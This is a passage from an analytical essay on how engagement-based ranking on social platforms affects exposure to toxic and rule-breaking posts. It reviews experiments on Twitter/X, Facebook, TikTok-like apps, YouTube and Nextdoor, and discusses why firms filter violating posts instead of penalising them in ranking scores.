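Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between quality and tricks using survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their personalised and chronological feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the reader judged the author to be, and quality by the number of likes. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalised feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Within the chronological feed, it was 0.14 for political tweets and indistinguishable from zero for non-political ones.

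Likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are also a form of engagement. The same numbers would appear if creators made no strategic choices and angry political tweets just attracted more likes. The data therefore give weak support for the model but fairly direct support for the second premise, at least for politics. The chronological result is particularly helpful because Twitter did not choose those tweets by predicted engagement. However, angry tweets are usually well within the rules.

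The model has no written rules, but adding one would have a predictable effect. If the platform capped tricks at 0.5 units and enforced the cap perfectly, tricks would still be the easiest way for creators to gain engagement up to that point. Everyone who wanted to compete at the top would use exactly 0.5, and posts would cluster just inside the limit, as Zuckerberg feared.

Cunningham has a separate model of why users never quite learn to ignore such posts. In it, honest publishers run only true headlines, while dishonest ones run whatever is most intriguing. Readers cannot tell them apart, so they discount a headline in proportion to how intriguing it is. Suppose there are equally many headlines of each kind, and readers become suspicious when a headline promises more than 2 units of interest. At equilibrium, half of the headlines that promise 4 units are false, as are three-quarters of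 those that promise 8. Readers keep clicking because the occasional true headline makes up for the false ones. Their scepticism limits the gains from lying but never eliminates them.

Troll farms on Facebook are the clearest real case of creators exploiting engagement ranking. These organised groups, many of them in Eastern Europe, published provocative posts for an audience in the United States. In 2019 Jeff Allen, then a data scientist at Facebook, found that they ran many of its most popular pages. The Conversation's *Facebook's algorithms fueled massive foreign propaganda campaigns during the 2020 election* reports that their pages reached 140 million American users a month and included the most popular pages for Christian and Black American content.

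The troll farms' main tactic was to copy posts that had already attracted a lot of engagement. This required no understanding of American politics or religion. Because ranking systems rely on past engagement, a post that did well for one page is likely to do well for the next page that publishes it. Three-quarters of the people who saw the troll farms' posts followed none of their pages; Facebook's recommender had put the posts in their feeds.

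The troll farms' success is better evidence that creators chase engagement than that posts close to breaking the rules get more of it, because much of what the farms copied may have been harmless. But copying multiplies whatever already ranks well, including borderline posts, and drives out other material. Cunningham believes that Facebook alienated its better creators partly by letting copied posts spread, and that they took their work to Instagram, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok.

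### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Ranking systems also change, because people's responses to one day's feed become training data for the next day's. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied this on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

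For about a week in spring 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the scores of these reminder videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once one reminder appeared in their feed, so it affected at most one video per person, on an app that shows the average user about 400 videos a day.

During the campaign week, people in the treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than people in the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include everyone assigned to the treatment, although only 18% received a reminder. The campaign had no detectable effect on people who never opened the app at night.

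Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the ranking system new information about its users. Suppose the system underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos. It seldom shows them any, so it seldom gets the data that would correct the estimate. When a reminder featuring a celebrity appears in the feed and the person watches it, the system begins to recommend more entertainment. The celebrity's advice to go to bed hardly matters, because the system records that the person watched but not what the celebrity said.

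The best evidence for this explanation comes from after the campaign, when the bonus no longer applied. Late-night use in the treated group remained between 3.6% and 6.9% higher for eight weeks. The mix of recommendations also changed, with the share of gaming videos about 4% higher than in the control group and the share of book videos about 2% lower. The categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds before the experiment.

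The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements, increasing people's interest in celebrities or in the app itself. Luo and colleagues cannot fully exclude this, but two findings count against it. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking system does not control, did not change. People also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered in almost every category, whether or not it had much to do with celebrities. Better matching of videos to viewers explains this more easily than advertising does. A further test looked for larger effects among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences were not statistically significant. The 14.75% may partly reflect the immediate appeal of the reminders, so the smaller effects in later weeks are a better measure of what the system learned.

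Celebrity videos break no rules, and the experiment did not involve borderline posts. But a system that learns only from whether people watch would learn a person's interest in injuries in the same way. If the classifiers miss a stunt video that breaks the rules and someone watches it to the end, a moderator's removing it an hour later may not be enough. The system may keep recommending similar videos to that person for weeks unless engineers also discard the record of that viewing.

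## Does ranking raise exposure, or follow users' tastes?

The third premise is that ranking increases exposure to posts that break the rules or come close to it, rather than simply showing people what they would have found in any feed. Researchers test this by comparing a ranked feed with another kind of feed, and the result depends heavily on which kind they choose.

### The choice of baseline

Suppose 2% of all posts on a platform are toxic, meaning rude or abusive. One user follows accounts whose posts are 6% toxic, and 10% of the posts this user has liked are toxic. This user's ranked feed is 8% toxic. Ranking has quadrupled the toxic share compared with a random selection of posts, and raised it by a third compared with a chronological feed of the accounts the user follows. It has lowered the toxic share by a fifth compared with the posts the user has liked.

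Comparing a ranked feed with a random one captures everything ranking does with the user's tastes, because a random feed ignores them. A chronological feed already reflects the user's choice of accounts, so comparing against it shows only what ranking adds to that choice. Comparing recommendations with the user's history tests whether they go beyond what the person already consumes. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) does this for films and fan fiction with content warnings. On a social platform, however, earlier recommendations helped to form that history.

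On Twitter and X, the chronological feed used as a baseline also draws on fewer accounts than the ranked feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the control group saw only posts and retweets from accounts they followed, newest first. But about half the posts in X timelines come from accounts the user does not follow, according to *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025). Switching between the two feeds therefore changes which posts can appear as well as their order. A ranked feed limited to followed accounts would separate the two effects, but outside researchers usually have to compare the feeds that X offers.

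Ranking also influences whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 28% more posts from such activists than the feeds of users who had stayed on the chronological setting, though this estimate comes from a small subsample. Switching in the other direction had no significant effect on the kinds of account people followed. A chronological feed can therefore reflect earlier ranking, so comparing a ranked feed with it may understate ranking's effect.

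Researchers must also choose between measuring the share of posts that are unwanted and the number. In a randomised experiment at Twitter, reported in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023), people with ranked timelines saw slightly lower rates of marginally abusive posts but more of them in total, because they used Twitter more. For example, someone who views 1,000 posts, 3% of them abusive, sees 30 abusive posts. Someone who views 1,300, 2.8% of them abusive, sees about 36, which would look like an improvement if researchers measured only the share.

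### Random delivery on an Indian video platform

The largest experiment replaced personalised ranking with something close to random delivery. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users, called TipTop in the paper to protect its identity. In February 2023, TipTop switched a random 2 million users to the new feed and kept 6 million others on the old one as a control group. Kalra analysed 231,814 of these 8 million users, all of whom used the platform in Hindi and had been active in December 2022. A post counted as toxic if Perspective, a Google classifier for abusive text, scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

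| Average per user, first month | Ranked feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

The number of toxic posts viewed fell by 27% because people saw fewer posts and a smaller share of them was toxic. Toxic posts made up 7.6% of views in the ranked group and 6.5% in the random group. If only the amount of viewing had changed, the average user would have seen 7.6% of 211 posts, or 16.1 toxic ones, which is 2.7 fewer than in the ranked feed. The smaller share of toxic posts accounts for a further drop of 2.3. Reduced viewing therefore explains about half of the fall.

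Time spent on the app fell by 35%, much more than the number of posts viewed, so people also spent less time on each post. Anyone who measured use by time would wrongly conclude that lower use explained the whole fall in exposure.

One version of the abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* attributes the fall mainly to lower platform use among people with a strong interest in toxic posts. The figures for these people suggest that the change in the mix of posts mattered at least as much. Kalra divided users into fifths by how toxic their feeds had been in December. In the top fifth, control users saw 38 toxic posts in a month. Random delivery led users in this fifth to view 23% fewer posts overall, which alone would have left them with about 29 toxic posts, but they saw only about 19.

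By contrast, the fifth of users with the least toxic feeds saw about 13 toxic posts a month under random delivery, compared with 10 under personalised ranking. On this platform, personalised ranking concentrated toxic posts on the people most likely to watch them, and it added more exposure for users with the most toxic feeds than it removed for those with the least.

Users' sharing changed less than their viewing. On average, people became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, while their overall sharing fell from 7.5 to 5.7 posts per hundred views. Kalra concludes that people keep their tastes and seek out what suits them. The toxic posts in the random feed may instead have been of a different kind, with broader appeal, which made them easier to share.

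Kalra also estimates how far sharing depends on the feed and how far on taste. If *q* is the toxic share of a person's feed and *p* is the person's taste for toxic posts, the toxic share of what they pass on is

*s* = *q*^θ × *p*^(1−θ)

The parameter θ ranges from 0, where only taste matters, to 1, where only the feed does. Kalra estimates it at 0.16. At that value, if someone with a taste for 10% toxic posts saw their feed drop from 10% toxic to 5%, about 9% of the posts they shared would still be toxic.

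This is a small response, but the model assumes that each person's feed matched their taste exactly before the experiment. This follows because the model's platform maximises use and loses viewers whenever it shows them more or fewer toxic posts than they want. Ranking in this model can never supply more toxic posts than a person wants, so the model cannot show whether real ranking does.

The random feed resembled what TipTop's system would recommend to someone with average tastes. The system represents each user's preferences as a list of numbers, and for the experiment engineers replaced these with random numbers close to the average user's. If toxic posts attract the average viewer too, a feed drawn at random from all uploads would have reduced exposure further.

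### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together.

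The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation here measures how much tweets in the chronological timeline vary.) Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

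These differences could still reflect taste, since people may like the angriest posts from the accounts they follow. So Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants wanted ranked tweets slightly more than chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. At least for politics, ranking favored tweets that people reacted to over tweets they said they wanted.

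Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from each person's roughly 20 tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and used the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one Twitter ranked, but hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from dropping tweets by opponents and attacks on the reader's own side.

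People may sincerely want to see some abusive posts, as long as the abuse is aimed at someone else. A ranking variant that broke ties against hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without making the feed more one-sided, which suggests that participants were indifferent to many of the hostile tweets. The variant had only 20 tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had already picked half of them. A real platform could choose from far more, so its results might be better.

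### Newer experiments on X and Bluesky

In the most recent audit of X, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 1,120 accounts with 14 invented personalities and ran them for 24 days, starting at the US election in November 2024. They used GPT-4o to choose, based on the account's personality, whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account used both the chronological Following feed and the ranked For You feed.

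Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were 39% more common in For You, at about 5.4%. The 95% confidence interval for that relative difference is wide, from 14% to 70%. The difference was 80% for left-leaning accounts and not significant for right-leaning ones.

X's ranked feed showed left-leaning accounts 22% more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did, and right-leaning accounts 25% more. Taste alone can't easily explain this, because a system that only matched posts to each account's politics would have treated the two groups differently. However, the accounts were all new and run by a model that the researchers had told to respond to at least one post in five, so established human users might get different feeds.

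*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) randomly assigned participants to X's ranked or chronological feed. According to the summary in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), the ranked feed showed people less news, but from less extreme and slightly more trustworthy sources.

X replaced its ranking system in January 2026, so all of these results describe earlier versions. The new system still ranks by predicted engagement, so similar effects are plausible, but the percentages will probably differ.

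Researchers can build feeds themselves to avoid depending on a company's changing code. A team led by William Brady did this on Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content. People with chronological feeds, or with feeds designed to include a wider range of views, saw less contentious material and still had a positive experience. Because the researchers knew how their algorithms worked, the study is useful evidence about engagement ranking in general.

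### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Around the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of academics gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of these feeds than of ranked feeds on both platforms. On Facebook, uncivil posts and posts containing slurs made up a smaller share. Ranking thus appeared to increase exposure to abuse while reducing exposure to unreliable sources.

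A likely reason is that Facebook's ranking also demoted some unreliable publishers, and a purely chronological feed removed those demotions along with the engagement ranking. Cunningham describes a 2018 Facebook test that ordered the feed mostly by time but kept the company's adjustments for harmful posts. The political share of the feed seems to have fallen in that test, whereas it rose by 15% in the 2020 test. The two tests differed in other ways, including how close they were to an election, but a chronological feed that keeps the safeguards is the better baseline for isolating the effect of engagement ranking.

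In the 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. If views fell in proportion to time, the average Facebook user saw 8% fewer political posts than before (0.80 × 1.15 = 0.92), even though those posts made up a larger share of the feed. This is only a rough estimate, because views and time can diverge, as they do in TipTop's figures.

The study's timing is also disputed. After the election, Meta introduced emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, and these changed the control group's ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, But Do They?*, showed that misinformation in the control group fell as a result. The experiment may have compared chronological feeds with a ranked feed that contained unusually little misinformation, and the finding that ranking reduced exposure to unreliable sources may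 not hold in ordinary months. If the measures also reduced the spread of abusive posts, the study understated how much Facebook's usual ranking increased exposure to them.

### Automated accounts on YouTube

Researchers studying YouTube have relied mainly on automated accounts. Haroon and colleagues gave such accounts politically slanted viewing histories and recorded what YouTube recommended. As the accounts kept watching, a growing but still small share of recommendations came from channels promoting conspiracy theories and similar material. But an account that watches whatever YouTube offers has no preferences of its own, so this method cannot show what a real person with the same history would have chosen.

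In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether YouTube's recommendations draw people towards more partisan videos than they would choose themselves. Their automated accounts first watched the same videos as a real user. Some then kept watching what that user watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan, and the difference was largest when the real user had watched a lot of partisan content.

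This does not necessarily contradict studies that find amplification. Kovacs and colleagues, for example, cite one in which YouTube amplified extreme content but Reddit and Gab did not. Recommendations can be more extreme than a neutral selection and still milder than what a committed viewer would pick, as in the example with toxic shares of 2%, 8% and 10%. YouTube had also spent years keeping borderline videos out of its recommendations, so audits done after that work measure the corrected system.

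### The case for taste

These results support a serious argument that users' tastes matter more than ranking. Milli and colleagues note that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. On TipTop, people who lost their personalised feeds used search more, and those with the strongest interest in toxic posts reported spending more time on other video apps. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts from people, who then spent less time on the platforms. On this view, if a platform stops recommending abusive posts, the audience for those posts will go elsewhere, and everyone else will lose a system that kept such posts away from them.

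The argument is strong against the claim that ranking creates the appetite for abuse, but the third premise doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that people with that appetite see more abuse than they would under a different ordering, and on TipTop they did. Users made up very little of the difference by searching, since posts found through search accounted for only 0.01% of views. Most people's interest in toxic posts was apparently too weak to make them go looking, so ranking matters because it removes that effort.

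The evidence that viewers moved to other apps is weaker, because it relies on self-reports and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Even if they did move, that would reduce exposure on TipTop, which is what TipTop's moderators have to deal with. Lower use is part of how ranking affects exposure rather than an alternative explanation, because a ranking system that keeps people watching for longer shows them more of everything, including toxic posts.

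Earlier feeds also partly shape users' tastes. The celebrity sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform changed people's recommendations for weeks. Someone whose viewing history suggests a taste for cruelty may have watched a few cruel videos because the system happened to offer them.

### From toxic posts to violating ones

None of these experiments counted violating posts. Kalra's threshold of 0.2 includes mild rudeness that many platforms allow. Morosini and colleagues used a different classifier with a threshold of 0.5, and Milli and colleagues relied on readers' impressions of anger and hostility. Gauthier and colleagues measured political leaning, which doesn't show whether a post is acceptable. Uncivil posts and slurs on Facebook are closer to what the rules prohibit, as are the marginally abusive tweets that Bandy and Lazovich studied, but many of those would also be borderline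 at most. None of the results cover nudity or dangerous stunts, the clearest examples of posts that gain from being near the limit.

Moderation makes ranking's effect on exposure to violating posts especially hard to measure. Suppose that without moderation, violating posts would get 300 of every 100,000 views in a ranked feed and 100 in a chronological one. Moderators and classifiers concentrate on posts that are spreading fast, so they might prevent 90% of the violating views in the ranked feed but only 60% in the chronological one. An experiment would then record 30 violating views in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological one. Ranking would appear to reduce exposure, even though it would triple exposure without moderation.

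Experiments on individual users also leave the supply of posts almost unchanged. TipTop gave the random feed to only 1% of its users, so creators' incentive to make what the ranked feed rewarded barely changed. If ranking encourages people to upload more posts near the limit of what the rules allow, both the ranked and comparison groups see those extra posts, so the difference between the groups doesn't include that effect.

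A platform could measure more directly how much ranking affects exposure to violating posts, without showing anyone a worse feed. For a sample of users, it could record the posts its ranking system would have chosen before any filtering, along with a chronological selection from the same candidates. Reviewers could then label both sets without knowing which was which. The difference in the share of violating posts between the two sets would show how much ranking adds.

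## Why firms filter afterwards instead of changing the objective

The fourth premise is that firms do not build their rules fully into the objective, although doing so looks easy. Engineers could subtract a classifier's estimate from each post's score, and the ranking system would push unwanted posts down by itself.

### Penalties and filters

Let *E* be a post's predicted engagement and *V* the estimated probability that it breaks the rules. A penalty subtracts a multiple of *V*:

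score = *E* − λ*V*

The weight λ is the amount of engagement the firm would give up to avoid showing one post that certainly breaks the rules. A filter leaves the score at *E* when *V* is below a threshold and otherwise withholds the post, which amounts to an unlimited penalty.

The table applies both methods to three invented videos, with λ = 0.5 and a filter threshold of 0.5.

| Video | *E* | *V* | Score with penalty | Score with filter |
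|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stunt that ends in a crash | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 | Not shown |
| Stunt that nearly does | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Cooking | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

With the penalty, the near miss scores 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 and falls below the cooking video, which scores 0.14. But the crash is so engaging that it still comes first. The filter blocks the crash but leaves the near miss above the cooking video. Raising λ above 0.63 would also push the crash below the cooking video, though an even more engaging crash could still rank above it.

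In theory, a firm that wants as much engagement as possible while keeping the expected number of violating views under a limit should add a penalty to its objective, ranking posts by *E* − λ*V* with λ just large enough to meet the limit. A filter that met the same limit would usually lose more engagement, because it treats equally risky posts the same, however popular they are. This result assumes that the estimates of *V* are accurate and that all violations are equally harmful.

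Most platforms penalise sensitive posts substantially in their rankings and lose some engagement and retention as a result. Cunningham writes that ranking formulas contain hundreds of adjustments, including some based on classifiers for spam, adult material and offensive posts. The remaining question is why these penalties are too weak or too narrow to replace filtering.

### Rule-breaking is harder to measure than clicks

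An app records every click automatically, but someone has to judge whether a post breaks a written rule, and people disagree. Cunningham argues that this is one reason platforms have been slow to improve the quality of what they rank. Predicting engagement is a well-defined problem with a record of success, while judgements of quality are open-ended and hard to validate. Engineers often add that engagement reveals what users want and that overriding it is paternalistic.

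Classifiers for toxic text show the difficulty. Detoxify, an open-source example, predicts the share of human raters who would call a comment toxic, so a score of 0.3 means about three in ten would. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that it gives 0.63 to a sentence that claims women are less smart than men but contains no abusive words. But its developers warn that harmless swearing can raise scores too much. And even if Detoxify perfectly predicted how raters would vote on rudeness, its scores would not show whether a comment breaks a particular platform's rules.

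The problem is worse when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts break a rule, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 999 harmless posts, or 1% of the harmless total. Only about 8% of the flagged posts break the rule, so an accurate value of *V* for a flagged post is 0.08. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.04, too little to push a popular video down the ranking. Multiplying λ by ten would demote the violating posts, but also 11 harmless posts for every violating one. A moderator who looks at all 1,089 flagged posts can usually tell which ones break the rule.

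Classifier errors are a good reason to have people review flagged posts. They are a weaker reason to leave the classifier's estimate out of the ranking score, since an automatic filter relies on the same estimate. Many of the errors that make it unfair to act against a single post also average out over millions of posts, so engineers can use an imperfect classifier to check whether new ranking weights increase hate speech overall, and reject them if they do. In a leaked internal document, Facebook staff said they could often tell when a ranking change was likely to increase hate speech, but could not demote the hateful posts without also demoting many others.

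### Reducing violations can cost engagement

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence that filtering is expensive. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and used a browser extension to record their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding posts and comments that scored above 0.3 for toxicity from about half of the participants, without telling them, and continued for six weeks.

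The extension hid 6.6% of the content that the three platforms would have shown the treated group. On Facebook, where it hid 4.9%, people spent 9.2% less time and received 27% fewer advertisements. Time on YouTube fell by 6.8%, while the change on Twitter was not statistically significant. Engagement fell more among people whose feeds had been more toxic to begin with.

The treated group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social networks such as Reddit. One of the researchers argues in *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (ProMarket, 2025) that platforms may invest too little in moderation because some of the engagement they lose by moderating goes to competitors.

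The size of these effects is uncertain. In the January 2025 version of the paper, the combined effect across the three platforms is significant only at the 10% level with standard errors clustered by person. Cunningham, commenting on an earlier version, was not convinced that the researchers had ruled out distortion from people dropping out. In the 2025 version, 91% of the treated group and 87.5% of the control group stayed to the end, a difference that was not significant. In the abstract they revised in May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report less time spent, less content consumed and fewer advertisements seen.

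Two trials on Nextdoor, a network where neighbours talk under their real names, found no such drawback. Grüning and Katsaros (2026) analysed 100,000 users in each trial in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments only after a member had reported them, by which time many people had read them. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%.

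The second trial began in November 2023. Software scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, and Nextdoor hid those scoring 0.7 or more from the treated group's feeds. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%. Neither trial detectably changed how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many advertisements they saw.

Both sets of results could be right, because the filters removed very different amounts. Only about 0.06% of the posts that Nextdoor's control group viewed were offensive. The second filter removed roughly one item in 1,000, counting comments as well as posts, while the extension removed one in 15. If use falls in proportion to the amount removed, the extension's effect on Facebook implies a drop of about 0.2% in use of Nextdoor.

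The second trial could not have detected a fall that small. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for visits from a 2.6% fall to a 1.1% rise. For advertisements, the best estimate is a fall of about 5%, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 1.5% rise. Grüning and Katsaros call filtering potentially low-risk for platforms, which is reasonable for visits but less well supported for advertising revenue.

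The extension also hid many mildly rude comments that Nextdoor would have left up. The platforms differed too, since someone who wants news of a local burglary has fewer alternatives than someone who wants an argument about politics.

These results suggest that the number of users a firm loses depends on how far its intervention reaches beyond clear violations. Removing the worst 0.1% of posts probably drives away few users. Cunningham estimates that sensitive posts typically affect retention by around 0.1% or less, and says that platforms often spend about 5% of their total costs on moderation. A firm willing to spend that much would probably accept so small a loss of users. Reducing the reach of the next 5% or so of posts, many of them within the rules, may drive away many more. Unlike a filter with a high threshold, a penalty affects those posts, which helps to explain why firms prefer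 filters.

Hiding toxic posts may also harm users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit and analysed results for 664 people. The extension cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.8% to almost nothing. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher than in the control group. Hiding the same amount of material at random had no such effect.

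The treated group also reported more loneliness, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from friends and other ordinary users. People still learn about a friend from that friend's rude posts. The study did not measure engagement, but it counts against the assumption that a cleaner feed always makes readers better off.

Firms run their own tests of how much safety measures reduce engagement. TikTok changed its recommender in 2021 to stop it from flooding users with harmful videos, but the company kept about 15 million Americans, 10% of its US users, on the old version for up to a year. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Bloomberg's account of a sealed internal document from March 2023. According to the document, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness". Firms routinely make such comparisons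 when they change a ranking system, but this change was a safety measure.

The group on the old version included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos in the teenager's feed over the final two weeks. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rule, while almost 10% broke the rules. These figures cannot establish what part the feed played in the death, and TikTok says it is committed to user safety. Filters that judge one video at a time would have left most of this feed in place, so reducing the concentration of sad but permitted videos requires a change to the ranking.

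### Growth and safety teams are separate

In a March 2026 BBC report, Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, said that its engineers paid little attention to what posts contained and saw each one as "just an ID". Ding compared them to a team that builds a car's engine and relies on another team to make good brakes. As TikTok improved the recommender almost weekly, Ding began to see more borderline posts.

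A firm with separate safety and ranking teams can still include content rules in the ranking score. The safety team can build a classifier, and the ranking team can add the classifier's output to the formula, as Facebook does. Who sets the size of the penalty matters more than whether the teams are separate.

Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, told the BBC that safety staff needed the agreement of the teams running Reels, Instagram's short-video service, to launch a safety feature there. He said those teams had an incentive to refuse because toxic posts attracted more engagement. He also shared internal research showing that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than elsewhere on Instagram.

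Another former senior employee said that Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels while refusing to give safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections. A former engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, worked on reducing borderline posts until a senior vice-president decided to stop limiting them. Tim linked the decision to competition from TikTok and worry about Meta's share price.

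Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain and pointed to its investment in safety. TikTok called the interviewees' claims fabricated and said its technology prevents harmful content from ever being viewed. The interviewees were critics who chose to come forward, and some were anonymous, but Motyl supported part of their account with internal documents.

If the accounts are accurate, the Reels teams resisted safety features because they expected to lose engagement, and they could resist because nobody on the safety side could overrule them. Merging the Reels and safety teams would not have helped if the merged team still had only a growth target. It might have helped to give the ranking team a limit on views of violating content, or to give the safety team control of λ.

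### Firms avoid being seen to judge content

Lowering the score of a lawful post can look like expressing an opinion, especially when the post is political. In 2016 critics attacked Facebook for using human judgement to decide which topics were "trending". Cunningham recalls that the company then replaced many projects that involved such judgement with automatic systems. In 2020 Facebook told engineers working on the feed to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to talk only about what users preferred.

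This caution leads platforms to use less accurate methods. Suppose that posts with an unusual pattern of resharing are more likely than others to be hateful, but that nine in ten are still harmless. It would be more accurate to give that pattern to a hate-speech classifier as one signal among many. According to Cunningham, platforms often demote every post with the pattern instead, including the harmless ones, partly because a rule about resharing looks neutral.

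X's published weights are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. They lower the scores of posts that users are predicted to report, mute or block, which lets X attribute a lower score to user behavior rather than to its own view of the post.

However, firms that want to avoid judging content should be more reluctant to remove posts than to demote them, because people notice removals. Removal may be easier to defend when a firm can point to a published rule, whereas demotion also affects posts that no rule forbids. The fear of seeming biased therefore explains weak, indirect penalties for borderline posts better than it explains weak penalties for clear violations.

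### The case for keeping moderation separate

Platforms also have good reasons to decide whether a post breaks the rules separately from deciding where it ranks. One is that people need to know which rule they have broken, and they cannot learn this from a low score, because a video can score low for being dangerous or for being dull.

Explanations may also change behaviour. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, cited by Grüning and Katsaros, found that people posted fewer similar comments after Facebook removed one of theirs and told them so. Hiding comments without notice had no significant effect. In the second Nextdoor trial, silent filtering also did not reduce the number of offensive posts people wrote. The notice may explain the difference, although removal and hiding differ in other ways. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify authors when they remove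 or demote a post.

Appeals also need a definite decision to reverse. In the example above, the near miss ranks below the cooking video when λ is 0.5, but if engineers cut λ to 0.3, the near miss scores 0.18 and the cooking video 0.144, so the order flips though the videos and rules are the same. If ranking weights also determined who had broken the rules, and changed as often as X's do, a post could be acceptable in September and unacceptable in October. A written rule with a separate review gives creators a more stable standard to follow.

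Separation can also protect safety decisions from growth targets. If engineers tuned λ by experiment, as they do most ranking weights, they would tend to reduce it whenever violating posts brought people back. A separate team can hold a threshold fixed, but only if it has the authority, and by Motyl's account Meta's safety staff did not.

Even a separate team may not be independent of the firm's other interests. A member of TikTok's trust and safety staff showed the BBC a case in which mockery comparing a politician to a chicken had higher priority than a 17-year-old's report of cyberbullying. The employee said managers told the team to keep these priorities. TikTok denied putting politics ahead of child safety and said dedicated teams handle child-safety cases in parallel.

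Separate filtering is most clearly justified for severe violations such as child abuse material. These posts are too rare for a ranking system to learn about from clicks, and a click doesn't indicate whether a post is abusive. Suppose one view in a million is of such a post, and engineers test a new ranking on half of a sample of 100 million views. If the new ranking raised the number of these views by a fifth, the test group would have about 60, compared with about 50 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time, so the firm could adopt the new ranking without noticing the harm.

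A finite penalty is also wrong in principle for these posts, because no amount of engagement makes them worth showing. The firm has to look for them directly and block them whatever their score.

A platform can accept all of these arguments and still account for the rules in its ranking. One team can write and enforce the rules, explain its decisions and hear appeals, while the ranking system lowers each post's score according to that team's estimate of how likely the post is to break the rules. The filter would block posts that must never appear, and the penalty would reduce the number of doubtful posts that reach a wide audience before anyone has reviewed them.

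## How ranking sets the size and speed of the moderation task

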